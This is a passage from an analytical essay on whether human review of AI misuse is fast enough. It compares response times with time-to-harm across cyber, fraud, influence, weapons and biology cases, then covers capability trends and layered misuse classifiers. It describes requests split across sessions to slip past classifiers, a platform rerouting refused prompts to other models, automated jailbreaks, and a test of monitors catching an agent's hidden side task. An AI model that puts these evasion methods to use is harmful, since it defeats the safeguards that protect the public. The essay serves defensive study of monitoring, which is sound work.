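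Clinical laboratories have stricter routines. Outside bodies send them samples with known contents and score the results, although the laboratory usually knows it is being tested. Under American federal rules, a technician who screens cervical smears may also read no more than 100 slides a day and must take a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses. A qualified colleague must reread at least a tenth of the cases the technician has called negative. An AI company could easily copy this last rule, without inventing any cases, by having a second person reread a random tenth of the flags that reviewers dismiss.

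Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test for internal agents, and OpenAI describes how it reviews customers' accounts without giving an error rate. Companies may run such tests privately. They have a reason to withhold some details, since someone who knew which cases reviewers tend to miss could exploit that. An overall miss rate for each broad kind of misuse would reveal much less.

Small tests can be useful. A team that reads 50 cases a week could add five fake cases a week and have 50 results after ten weeks. If the reviewers missed five of the 50, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. A test of this size is too imprecise to compare two good teams, but it would reveal a team that was missing half of the fake cases.

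Fakes work best when the right answer is clear, as with a request for working malware. A decision like the one about Tumbler Ridge is harder to test, because nobody can know whether the user in a fictional conversation would have gone on to kill. A company could instead mix old cases in which the user later carried out an attack with similar cases in which no attack followed, and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. The results would be rough because there are few attacks to draw on, but they would give some idea of how many harmless people reviewers would report to the police under the new criteria for each attacker they identify.

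## How quickly does misuse do its harm?

Human review can prevent a harm only if the response time, R, is shorter than H, the time from the first detectable activity to irreversible harm. Suppose a fraudster starts drafting messages with a chatbot on Monday and the first victim sends money on Thursday. For that victim, H is three days. A reviewer who closes the account a week later is too late for that victim, but in time for anyone who would have paid the week after.

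The developer's deadline is often earlier than H. If the fraudster has everything they need from the chatbot by Monday evening, a ban on Tuesday won't stop the fraud, and only someone else, such as a bank or the police, can still intervene.

The response times that companies report for their own agents have to serve as a yardstick. The response time was at most 168 minutes for the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot, and it is about an hour under OpenAI's newer targets. For Anthropic's reviews of internal transcripts, it is usually less than a week.

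### Intrusions that take hours

The fastest documented cases are break-ins to computer networks. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one, the attackers started with a stolen developer token, a credential that lets software log in, and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. At a business software company, attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Another affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

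A response as fast as OpenAI's 168 minutes would have come 12 minutes before the three-hour takeover was complete. A one-hour response would have come two hours before, and a review the next morning would have been too late. Even a quick ban might not have been enough, because closing an attacker's account doesn't remove them from the victim's network. They can continue by hand or with another model until the victim locks them out.

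The owner of a cloud system can usually reverse a takeover by cancelling the stolen credentials and rebuilding, but can't undo the copying of data. The attackers collected data from the victim's internal stores after the three-hour takeover, so H was somewhat longer than three hours, though Anthropic does not give the figure.

These cases are good evidence for the third premise, that some misuse finishes before people can act. Anthropic banned the accounts only after the takeover and the thefts had happened. It doesn't say when its systems first flagged the activity, so the delay could have been in detection, review or intervention.

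An attacker with many targets gives reviewers more chances to intervene. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, reusing an approach that had worked once. The criminal wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a response that took a day would have come too late for seven or eight companies but spared the other 22 or so, while one that took a week would have spared none.

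### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides an earlier benchmark. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected.

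Ten days is a long time compared with an intrusion that takes hours. Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because banning the first account investigators found could have alerted the group before they found the rest. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so its full response time is unknown. It says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which suggests that a shorter campaign might have escaped notice.

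The attackers also had people checking Claude's work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking and approving the work. In another, extracting data took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. The attackers could review quickly because Claude wrote them summaries and they already knew what it was doing. A reviewer at Anthropic would have had to work that out from requests disguised as legitimate security testing. The attackers did lose some time because Claude sometimes reported stolen credentials that didn't work.

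Together, the two examples involved between three and ten hours of AI work. The three-hour takeover in the 2026 report is therefore weak evidence that intrusions have become faster, especially as the tasks differed. The change in who carries them out is clearer. The 2025 group was well resourced and state-sponsored, but by 2026 Anthropic was finding similar methods among criminals and lone activists. More attackers mean more cases for the same reviewers, which lengthens R even if H stays the same.

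### Cyber campaigns that last for weeks

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform.

A month is longer than any of the response times above, but the attacker used stolen access keys throughout the campaign. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners, so they were harder to recognise as misuse. ShinyHunters affiliates used another stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. In such cases, H may be much longer than the time during which a reviewer has something suspicious to look at.

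Extortion adds a second deadline for detection, which is when the ransom is due. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude against at least 17 organisations in a month, then gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. Nobody can reverse the theft by then, but a developer that finds the stolen data in a user's conversations within two days can still warn the victim and help the police before the victim pays.

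An espionage operation shows how automation can undo a defender's success. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state, and counts more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. A defender who needs a day to analyse malware and write a new rule gains little if the attackers replace the malware within an hour. Anthropic says only that attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory". It disrupted the operation at some point between December 2025 and August 2026 but does not say how long it had lasted. Because the rebuilding depended on Claude, banning the accounts should have stopped it, at least until the group moved to another model.

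Much cyber misuse gives earlier warning because it is preparation for an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used it to spread through a network they had already entered. Attackers may need days to harm a victim while they are still writing malware, but only hours once they are inside a network.

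That warning time may be getting shorter. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and more of the users were working inside live networks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

### Fraud

Fraud usually does its harm through a series of payments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. One network, very likely in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them for larger and larger payments, up to a final one the scammers called the "kill".

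OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. At 300 a month, each day of delay would mean about ten more victims. Someone who has already made two payments can still be saved from making the third, but banning the scammers from ChatGPT might not be enough, because the conversation was on Telegram and they could continue it without ChatGPT. Someone would also have to warn the victim or block the payment.

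Fraudsters also return to people who have already lost money. OpenAI found another group, again very likely in Cambodia, posing as law firms that could recover victims' losses for a fee. Even a late response to the first fraud could therefore prevent a second, if it includes warning victims about these offers.

Extra time helps reviewers only if they are looking at evidence that can reveal the misuse. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of dating apps, talking to at least 25,000 people who thought they were human. The apps charged users for messages and matches. Each exchange looked like ordinary companionship role-play and showed no sign of the deception or the charges. A reviewer could have spent all day on one conversation and reasonably dismissed it. To recognise the fraud, someone had to discover that thousands of personas belonged to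 the same business.

### Influence operations

Propaganda that hardly anyone sees may do little harm even if the response is slow. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that was writing and rewriting articles with Claude. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, a strong sign of coordination. Anthropic lists the operation among those it disrupted from December onwards, so at least eleven weeks passed before effective action. By then the network had produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified had drawn little observable engagement.

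Companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One to Category Six. Category One is for content confined to one community on one platform. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts two Chinese campaigns in this category. They posted comments and cartoons about data centres, electricity prices and tariffs, and most of the posts attracted little or no response.

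Some operations reach many more people. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America and rated it Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation banned at the same time had placed almost 100 articles under false names. A faster ban might not have hindered the Russian campaign much. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and much of what their front organisation published was original work by local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

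The date of the vote sets a deadline for stopping misuse aimed at an election, so a response time that is ample in one country could be too slow in another. A former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude to spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic includes this among the operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so its action came at least two months after the vote. In Kenya, well before the 2027 general election, Anthropic removed an account producing fake grassroots posts that had not spread beyond a single platform.

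### Weapons and biological research

Weapons development leaves people more time to act, because builders need parts, tests and skilled staff as well as software. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Similarly, a national surveillance platform in Mali, built with Claude's help, could keep running after Anthropic banned its developer.

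The signs of a weapons programme may be spread over months and across many accounts. The Yemeni group divided its work among separate sessions, a tactic that can also get requests past classifiers. Freelancers in Russia began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to build a swarm of attack drones meant to choose targets without human approval. Anthropic linked them to nine accounts, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic disrupted the project by the end of August, within about 15 weeks. By then the software had run in simulation and on real circuit boards, though Anthropic doesn't report a working swarm.

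The clearest sign of misuse sometimes comes late. A researcher in China developed 12 versions of software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A reviewer who had dismissed the early work as an abstract simulation would have had to reassess it. Requests to buy military goods can be even harder to recognise. Anthropic found a Russian buyer using Claude to arrange supplies through other countries, and each quotation or supplier search looked ordinary on its own.

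In biology, a user can get the help they want long before any physical harm is possible. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu. Classifiers had restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judges gave limited help. Another person used a reseller to access the more capable Claude Opus 5, which drafted an entire grant application for pox virus research in about an hour. The laboratory work would presumably take months or years. A reviewer who read the conversation a week later could not withdraw the help, but a government or funding body would still have time to stop the research if it was dangerous.

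Deciding whether suspicious activity is dangerous can take longer than finding it. Studies of how a virus evades the immune system can contribute to a vaccine or to a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its five biological cases meant harm. The company cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If people inside such a programme can be unaware of its purpose, a reviewer who sees only a few of their conversations may well miss it too.

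A ban can also fail to last. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and banned the associated accounts that month. The operator regained access within days, and later changed the platform to send prompts to other companies' models when Claude would refuse them. R was a few weeks at most if it ends at the first ban, but if it ends only when the operator loses access for good, it was still running when Anthropic published the case.

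The number of cases, at least, may be manageable. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A small team of specialists could study that many closely, but they would have to catch nearly every dangerous one. If reviewers stop 95 of 100 fraud operations, they have prevented most of the harm. With the same success rate against attempts to create a pandemic virus, any one of the five they missed could cause more deaths than all the other misuse in this section.

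### How companies choose the cases they publish

Almost everything known about these timelines comes from companies describing misuse they caught, and they publish only some of those cases. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as its most notable and novel. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. For instance, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* takes its figures of three hours and 34 hours from Anthropic.

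Short operations are probably underrepresented in the threat reports, because monitors have fewer chances to notice them. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of detecting an operation on each day it runs. It will catch 5% of operations that last one day and 79% of those that last 30 (1 − 0.95³⁰). If both kinds are equally common, its records will contain about 16 month-long operations for every one-day operation, and fast misuse will look rare. The choice of what to publish may have the opposite effect, since a three-hour takeover is a more striking example than a fraud that ran for months. The threat reports show that some misuse is too fast for human review, but they can't show what share is.

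The amount of harm is uncertain too. OpenAI based its estimates of the dating scam's harm largely on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and could not verify the estimates. Scammers may exaggerate their earnings to impress a boss, and when a victim never complains, there is no other record of the loss.

Companies could make the timing much easier to judge by publishing when four events happened in each case: the first harmful activity, the first flag, the first effective action and the first irreversible harm. Outsiders could then compare R with H directly, and rounded times would give attackers little help. OpenAI published most of these times for the internal agent it stopped in 168 minutes.

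Any comparison is rough for now. The companies don't report times for a single fraud victim or for laboratory work, so the table below uses estimates for both.

| Kind of misuse | Time to harm | Is the harm reversible? | Can human review be in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at one organisation | Hours | Owners can regain control of systems, but not of copied data | Only with a prompt flag and staff able to act within an hour or two |
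| Cyber campaign against many organisations | Days to a month or more | As above, for each victim | Usually too late for the first victims, often in time for later ones |
| Fraud | Days to weeks for each victim | Victims seldom recover all their money | Yes, for later payments and later victims |
| Influence operation | Weeks to months, or by a fixed date such as an election | Partly, though corrections may not reach everyone | Often, and many operations never find an audience |
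| Weapons development | Months or longer | Developers can't take back software or knowledge, and deaths are permanent | Yes, if someone connects the scattered signs before the builders can do without the model |
| Biological research | An hour to weeks for the AI's help, then months or years in a laboratory | A release might be impossible to contain | Often too late to withhold the help, but in time for others to stop the work if they recognise the danger |

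## How fast are new models and new abilities arriving?

Reviewers learn what misuse looks like from the models they already know. The fourth premise of the case against relying on people is that new models change what misuse looks like faster than reviewers and rules adapt. Testing this means comparing how quickly models change with how long it takes to review a case, retrain a classifier or write a rule.

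### Counting releases

In 2026 the leading developers often released new models within weeks of each other. The table lists some of the main ones. "By" before a date means that someone had published a test or score of the model by then. Several dates come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models.

| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February |
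| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | By 20 April, not generally available |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | By 5 May |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By 28 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Late September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | By 23 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | By 28 October, for selected users |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | By 17 November |
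| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November |

Google released models the fastest in the autumn. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Neon was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, which makes the average gap about 16 days. After Opus 4.6, Anthropic released at least five more models by 9 November, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which are not in the table, so its average gap was eight weeks at most. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two months before Opus 4.6, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. It released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven months after GPT-5.2, with at least three models in between, so its average gap was less than three months. Any release missing from these counts would make the average gaps shorter.

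Together, the three companies released at least six models in the seven weeks to 18 November, or about one every eight days. Each company's reviewers need to learn only their own company's models, but someone who wants help with a crime can try all three companies' models.

### Why release dates are a poor guide to danger

Many new models add little to what existing models can already do. For example, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. This matched Claude Fable 5.1 but was lower than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A fraudster who could already use those models gained little from Argon, unless Google's safeguards were weaker.

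Claude Mythos Preview was a much bigger change, at least for hacking. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which the model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so these results don't show that it could break into a well-protected company. They do change what a reviewer should look for, because someone who can hand over the whole attack may type only a few lines instead of leaving a trail of suspicious questions about each step.

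An earlier version of Mythos Preview had done less well in AISI's tests. A company that updated its reviewers' guidance only when it announced a new model would have missed the improvement. Users can also get more out of an unchanged model by building a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

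### General ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year.

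Scores in the autumn of 2026 were above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. A line rising 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then if it started from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, or 169 if it started from o3 in April 2025, so Fable 5.2 came four to six months early. Claude Opus 5.5 had shared first place in October but lost it about six weeks after its release.

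A few high scores are weak evidence of a lasting change. According to IFP, an American think tank, Epoch's data still showed no recent speed-up in August 2026. The scores are also imprecise. For example, the 90% confidence interval for o1-mini is 133 to 138. A point on the index has no meaning outside it, so nobody can say how much more harm a criminal could do with a model that scores 174 than with one that scores 169. Because the index combines many subjects, a model could also become much better at hacking while its overall score hardly changed.

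### The length of tasks that models can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, the "50% time horizon". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a person three hours, though it may finish them much faster.

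Understanding AI puts the horizon at 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that was much too conservative. But she also warns against taking the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

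The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some of these times are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stability of the doubling time is reassuring because comparing AI progress with the speed of review requires only that figure.

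However, doublings may not all be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so recent doublings are more comparable with each other than with those of 2023.

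A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with what companies report about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend.

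*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some misuse also requires judgement, such as deciding how to reassure a suspicious victim. For that kind of misuse, the benchmark trend may overstate how quickly criminals' tools are improving.

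### Hacking and biology

AISI's cyber tests are the most directly relevant to misuse. In these tests, models try to find and exploit weaknesses in test systems, and AISI estimates the length of the tasks they can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether those two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

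The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used METR's method with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI has few tasks hard enough to test the best models, though. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all. AISI is building harder tests, including some with active defenders. Its experience is an example of the fourth premise. Within months of estimating how fast models were improving, its specialists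 had to revise the estimate, and new models then exceeded the revised estimate.

In biology, AISI compares models with people instead of giving a doubling time. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus in a laboratory, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. AISI had some of the model-written plans checked for feasibility in a laboratory. A novice with a feasible plan must still do the laboratory work, so the ratio doesn't directly measure risk. None of these measures covers fraud, although it is among the most common kinds of misuse that companies describe.

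### Is progress speeding up?

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that, on tasks where success is clearly defined, the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

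METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's version of the Epoch index gives 1.9 times, but the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. It is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

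METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. If that is right, better models could shorten the wait for the next ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Commentators disagree about whether the data show a lasting acceleration or a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits METR's graph well.

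Reviewers could catch up after a single jump and then return to their old pace, but a lasting acceleration would require them to adapt faster permanently. Companies get some warning, since customers can't misuse a model before it is released.

### Which human processes fall behind?

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months, or 120 days, which is close to the estimates for software and cyber tasks. If a human process takes T days and an ability doubles every D days, the ability doubles T/D times during the process.

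The table applies this to response times from earlier sections and to a hypothetical eight-month process for making a new rule. The last column makes the unproven assumption that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up also applies to task length, which would cut the doubling time to 60 days.

| Process | Time taken | Doublings (D = 120 days) | Doublings (D = 60 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops one of its own agents | 2.5 hours | 0.001 | 0.002 |
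| Anthropic reviews an internal transcript | Up to a week | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Anthropic investigates the 2025 espionage campaign | 10 days | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Anthropic freezes and repairs its training environments | About a month | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| An organisation makes a new rule | 8 months | 2 | 4 |

Reviews of single cases are keeping pace with new models. In a week, the length of task that models can do grows by about 4% if it doubles every 120 days, and by about 8% if it doubles every 60. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps as large as Mythos arrive every week or even every day, which would make a week-long review too slow. Progress in the measurements above is far slower than that. A week is still far too long to stop a three-hour intrusion, but reviewers already had that problem with the models they know.

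Rule-making is in a much worse position. Suppose a rule takes eight months to draft and bring into effect, and task length doubles twice in that time. If models could do 12-hour tasks when drafting began, they could do 48-hour tasks when the rule took effect. With a 60-day doubling time, they could do 192-hour tasks, equal to about five working weeks. Legislation often takes longer than eight months.

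Retraining classifiers and reviewers falls somewhere in between. If retraining takes two months and task length doubles every 120 days, task length grows by about 41% in that time. How much this matters depends on the type of misuse. Requests for help with a dangerous pathogen will probably contain much the same words whichever model receives them, and a romance scam in 2026 reads much like one from 2024. Hacking is changing faster, because models have gone from helping with single steps to carrying out whole attacks. I therefore expect the fourth premise to hold most strongly for cyber misuse.

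Averages also understate how hard it is to keep up when an ability arrives all at once. Suppose a company releases a model every eight weeks and needs 12 weeks after each release to study how people misuse it and update its guidance. By the time the guidance for one model is ready, the next has been out for four weeks, so the guidance is always at least one model behind. To catch up, the company would have to study misuse faster, start before the release, or release models less often.

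### Could detectors improve just as fast?

A company that sells its newest model can also use it to look for misuse. If detection improves with every release, the fourth premise may be true of people but not of the system as a whole.

Safeguards have sometimes improved very quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of the better-protected model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if improvement continued at that rate, the effort required would double about every five weeks, much faster than any of the abilities above. AISI also found that safeguards varied between models and that every system it tested had weaknesses. Automation can help attackers too. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for producing jailbreaks,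 inputs that get past safeguards, which worked against the best-defended systems.

METR (2026) tested how well one model can supervise another. One model worked on a software task, sometimes while also pursuing a second task, and another model reviewed its actions and tried to detect the second task. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company that upgraded its monitor with every release might therefore only hold its accuracy steady, while one that kept an old monitor to save money would presumably become less accurate. The experiment tested agents with a second task, not users with a harmful purpose, so it is indirect evidence about misuse. But companies get access to their strongest models before customers do, and could use those models as monitors.

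Better models help human reviewers less directly. The models can filter flags more accurately and write better summaries, but a company still has to train its staff, decide when to call the police and give someone the authority to act. If detection keeps up with new models, it will probably be because software has taken over more of the recognition of misuse, including some decisions that people now make.

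## What would automated monitoring require?

To recognise misuse before people do, software has to check every exchange at a price the developer will pay and be accurate enough for customers to tolerate it. GovAI's August 2026 review, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, lists monitoring as one of five safeguards that developers use, alongside filtering the training data, training the model further afterwards, controlling who gets access and testing before release. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), nearly every frontier system has some monitoring, though its rigour varies.

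### From a cheap check to a person

The usual design is a series of checks, each of which costs more than the one before and handles less of the traffic.

The first check covers everything, so it must be cheap. It is often a probe, a small formula applied to the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

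p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers find w and b by fitting the formula to examples labelled harmful or harmless. A single odd word can push the score up, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages the score over 16 tokens when training its probe.

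If the probe's score passes a threshold, software sends the exchange to a second, stronger classifier. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic, this is a small language model that reads the question and the answer together. The final score is 55% the probe's score and 45% the classifier's. Using both helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

If the final score is high, software may cut off the answer, hold an agent's next action, or mark the account so that other software examines its history. People review cases last. In describing how companies monitor their internal agents, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) calls this stage "bounded human audit" because people read only a limited number of cases.

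The question about getting a knife past courthouse scanners would probably get a high score from the probe. The second classifier could consider the forty pages of a novel that came before the question and let the answer through. Many false positives from the probe are acceptable because it only sends exchanges on for a closer look.

### What the checks cost

Suppose the first check costs 1% as much as running the model, the second costs 50% as much, and the first passes 5% of traffic to the second. Together they would add 1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5% to the cost of running the model, compared with 50% for running only the second check on all traffic. If the first check passed on 20% of traffic, the total would rise to 11%.

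The first check runs on every exchange, so even a small cost per exchange adds up. Cunningham and colleagues tried a version in which both checks were language models and the first cost about a third as much as the second. Only about 10% of traffic reached the second check, so the first accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Using a probe for the first check removes nearly all of that cost because the model has already computed the activations the probe reads. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

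Anthropic once estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer design adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4. At 1%, cost is a poor reason to check only a sample of traffic, as Anthropic did with some of its internal agents. However, the 1% covers only detection of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Extra probes for fraud or malware would cost almost nothing, but they would send more traffic to the second check.

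Layering also increases the number of missed cases. If the first check passes on 95% of misuse and the second catches 95% of the misuse it receives, the system catches about 90%. Developers can reduce this loss by lowering the first check's threshold, but they then have to pay for more second checks.

### How well do the classifiers work?

Anthropic described its first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). It trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, and added 23.7% to running costs.

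Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, scoring exchanges without blocking any. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges would therefore have ended in a refusal.

They also paid people to attack each design. In the table below, a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

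| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer (the 2025 approach) | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe (2026) | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

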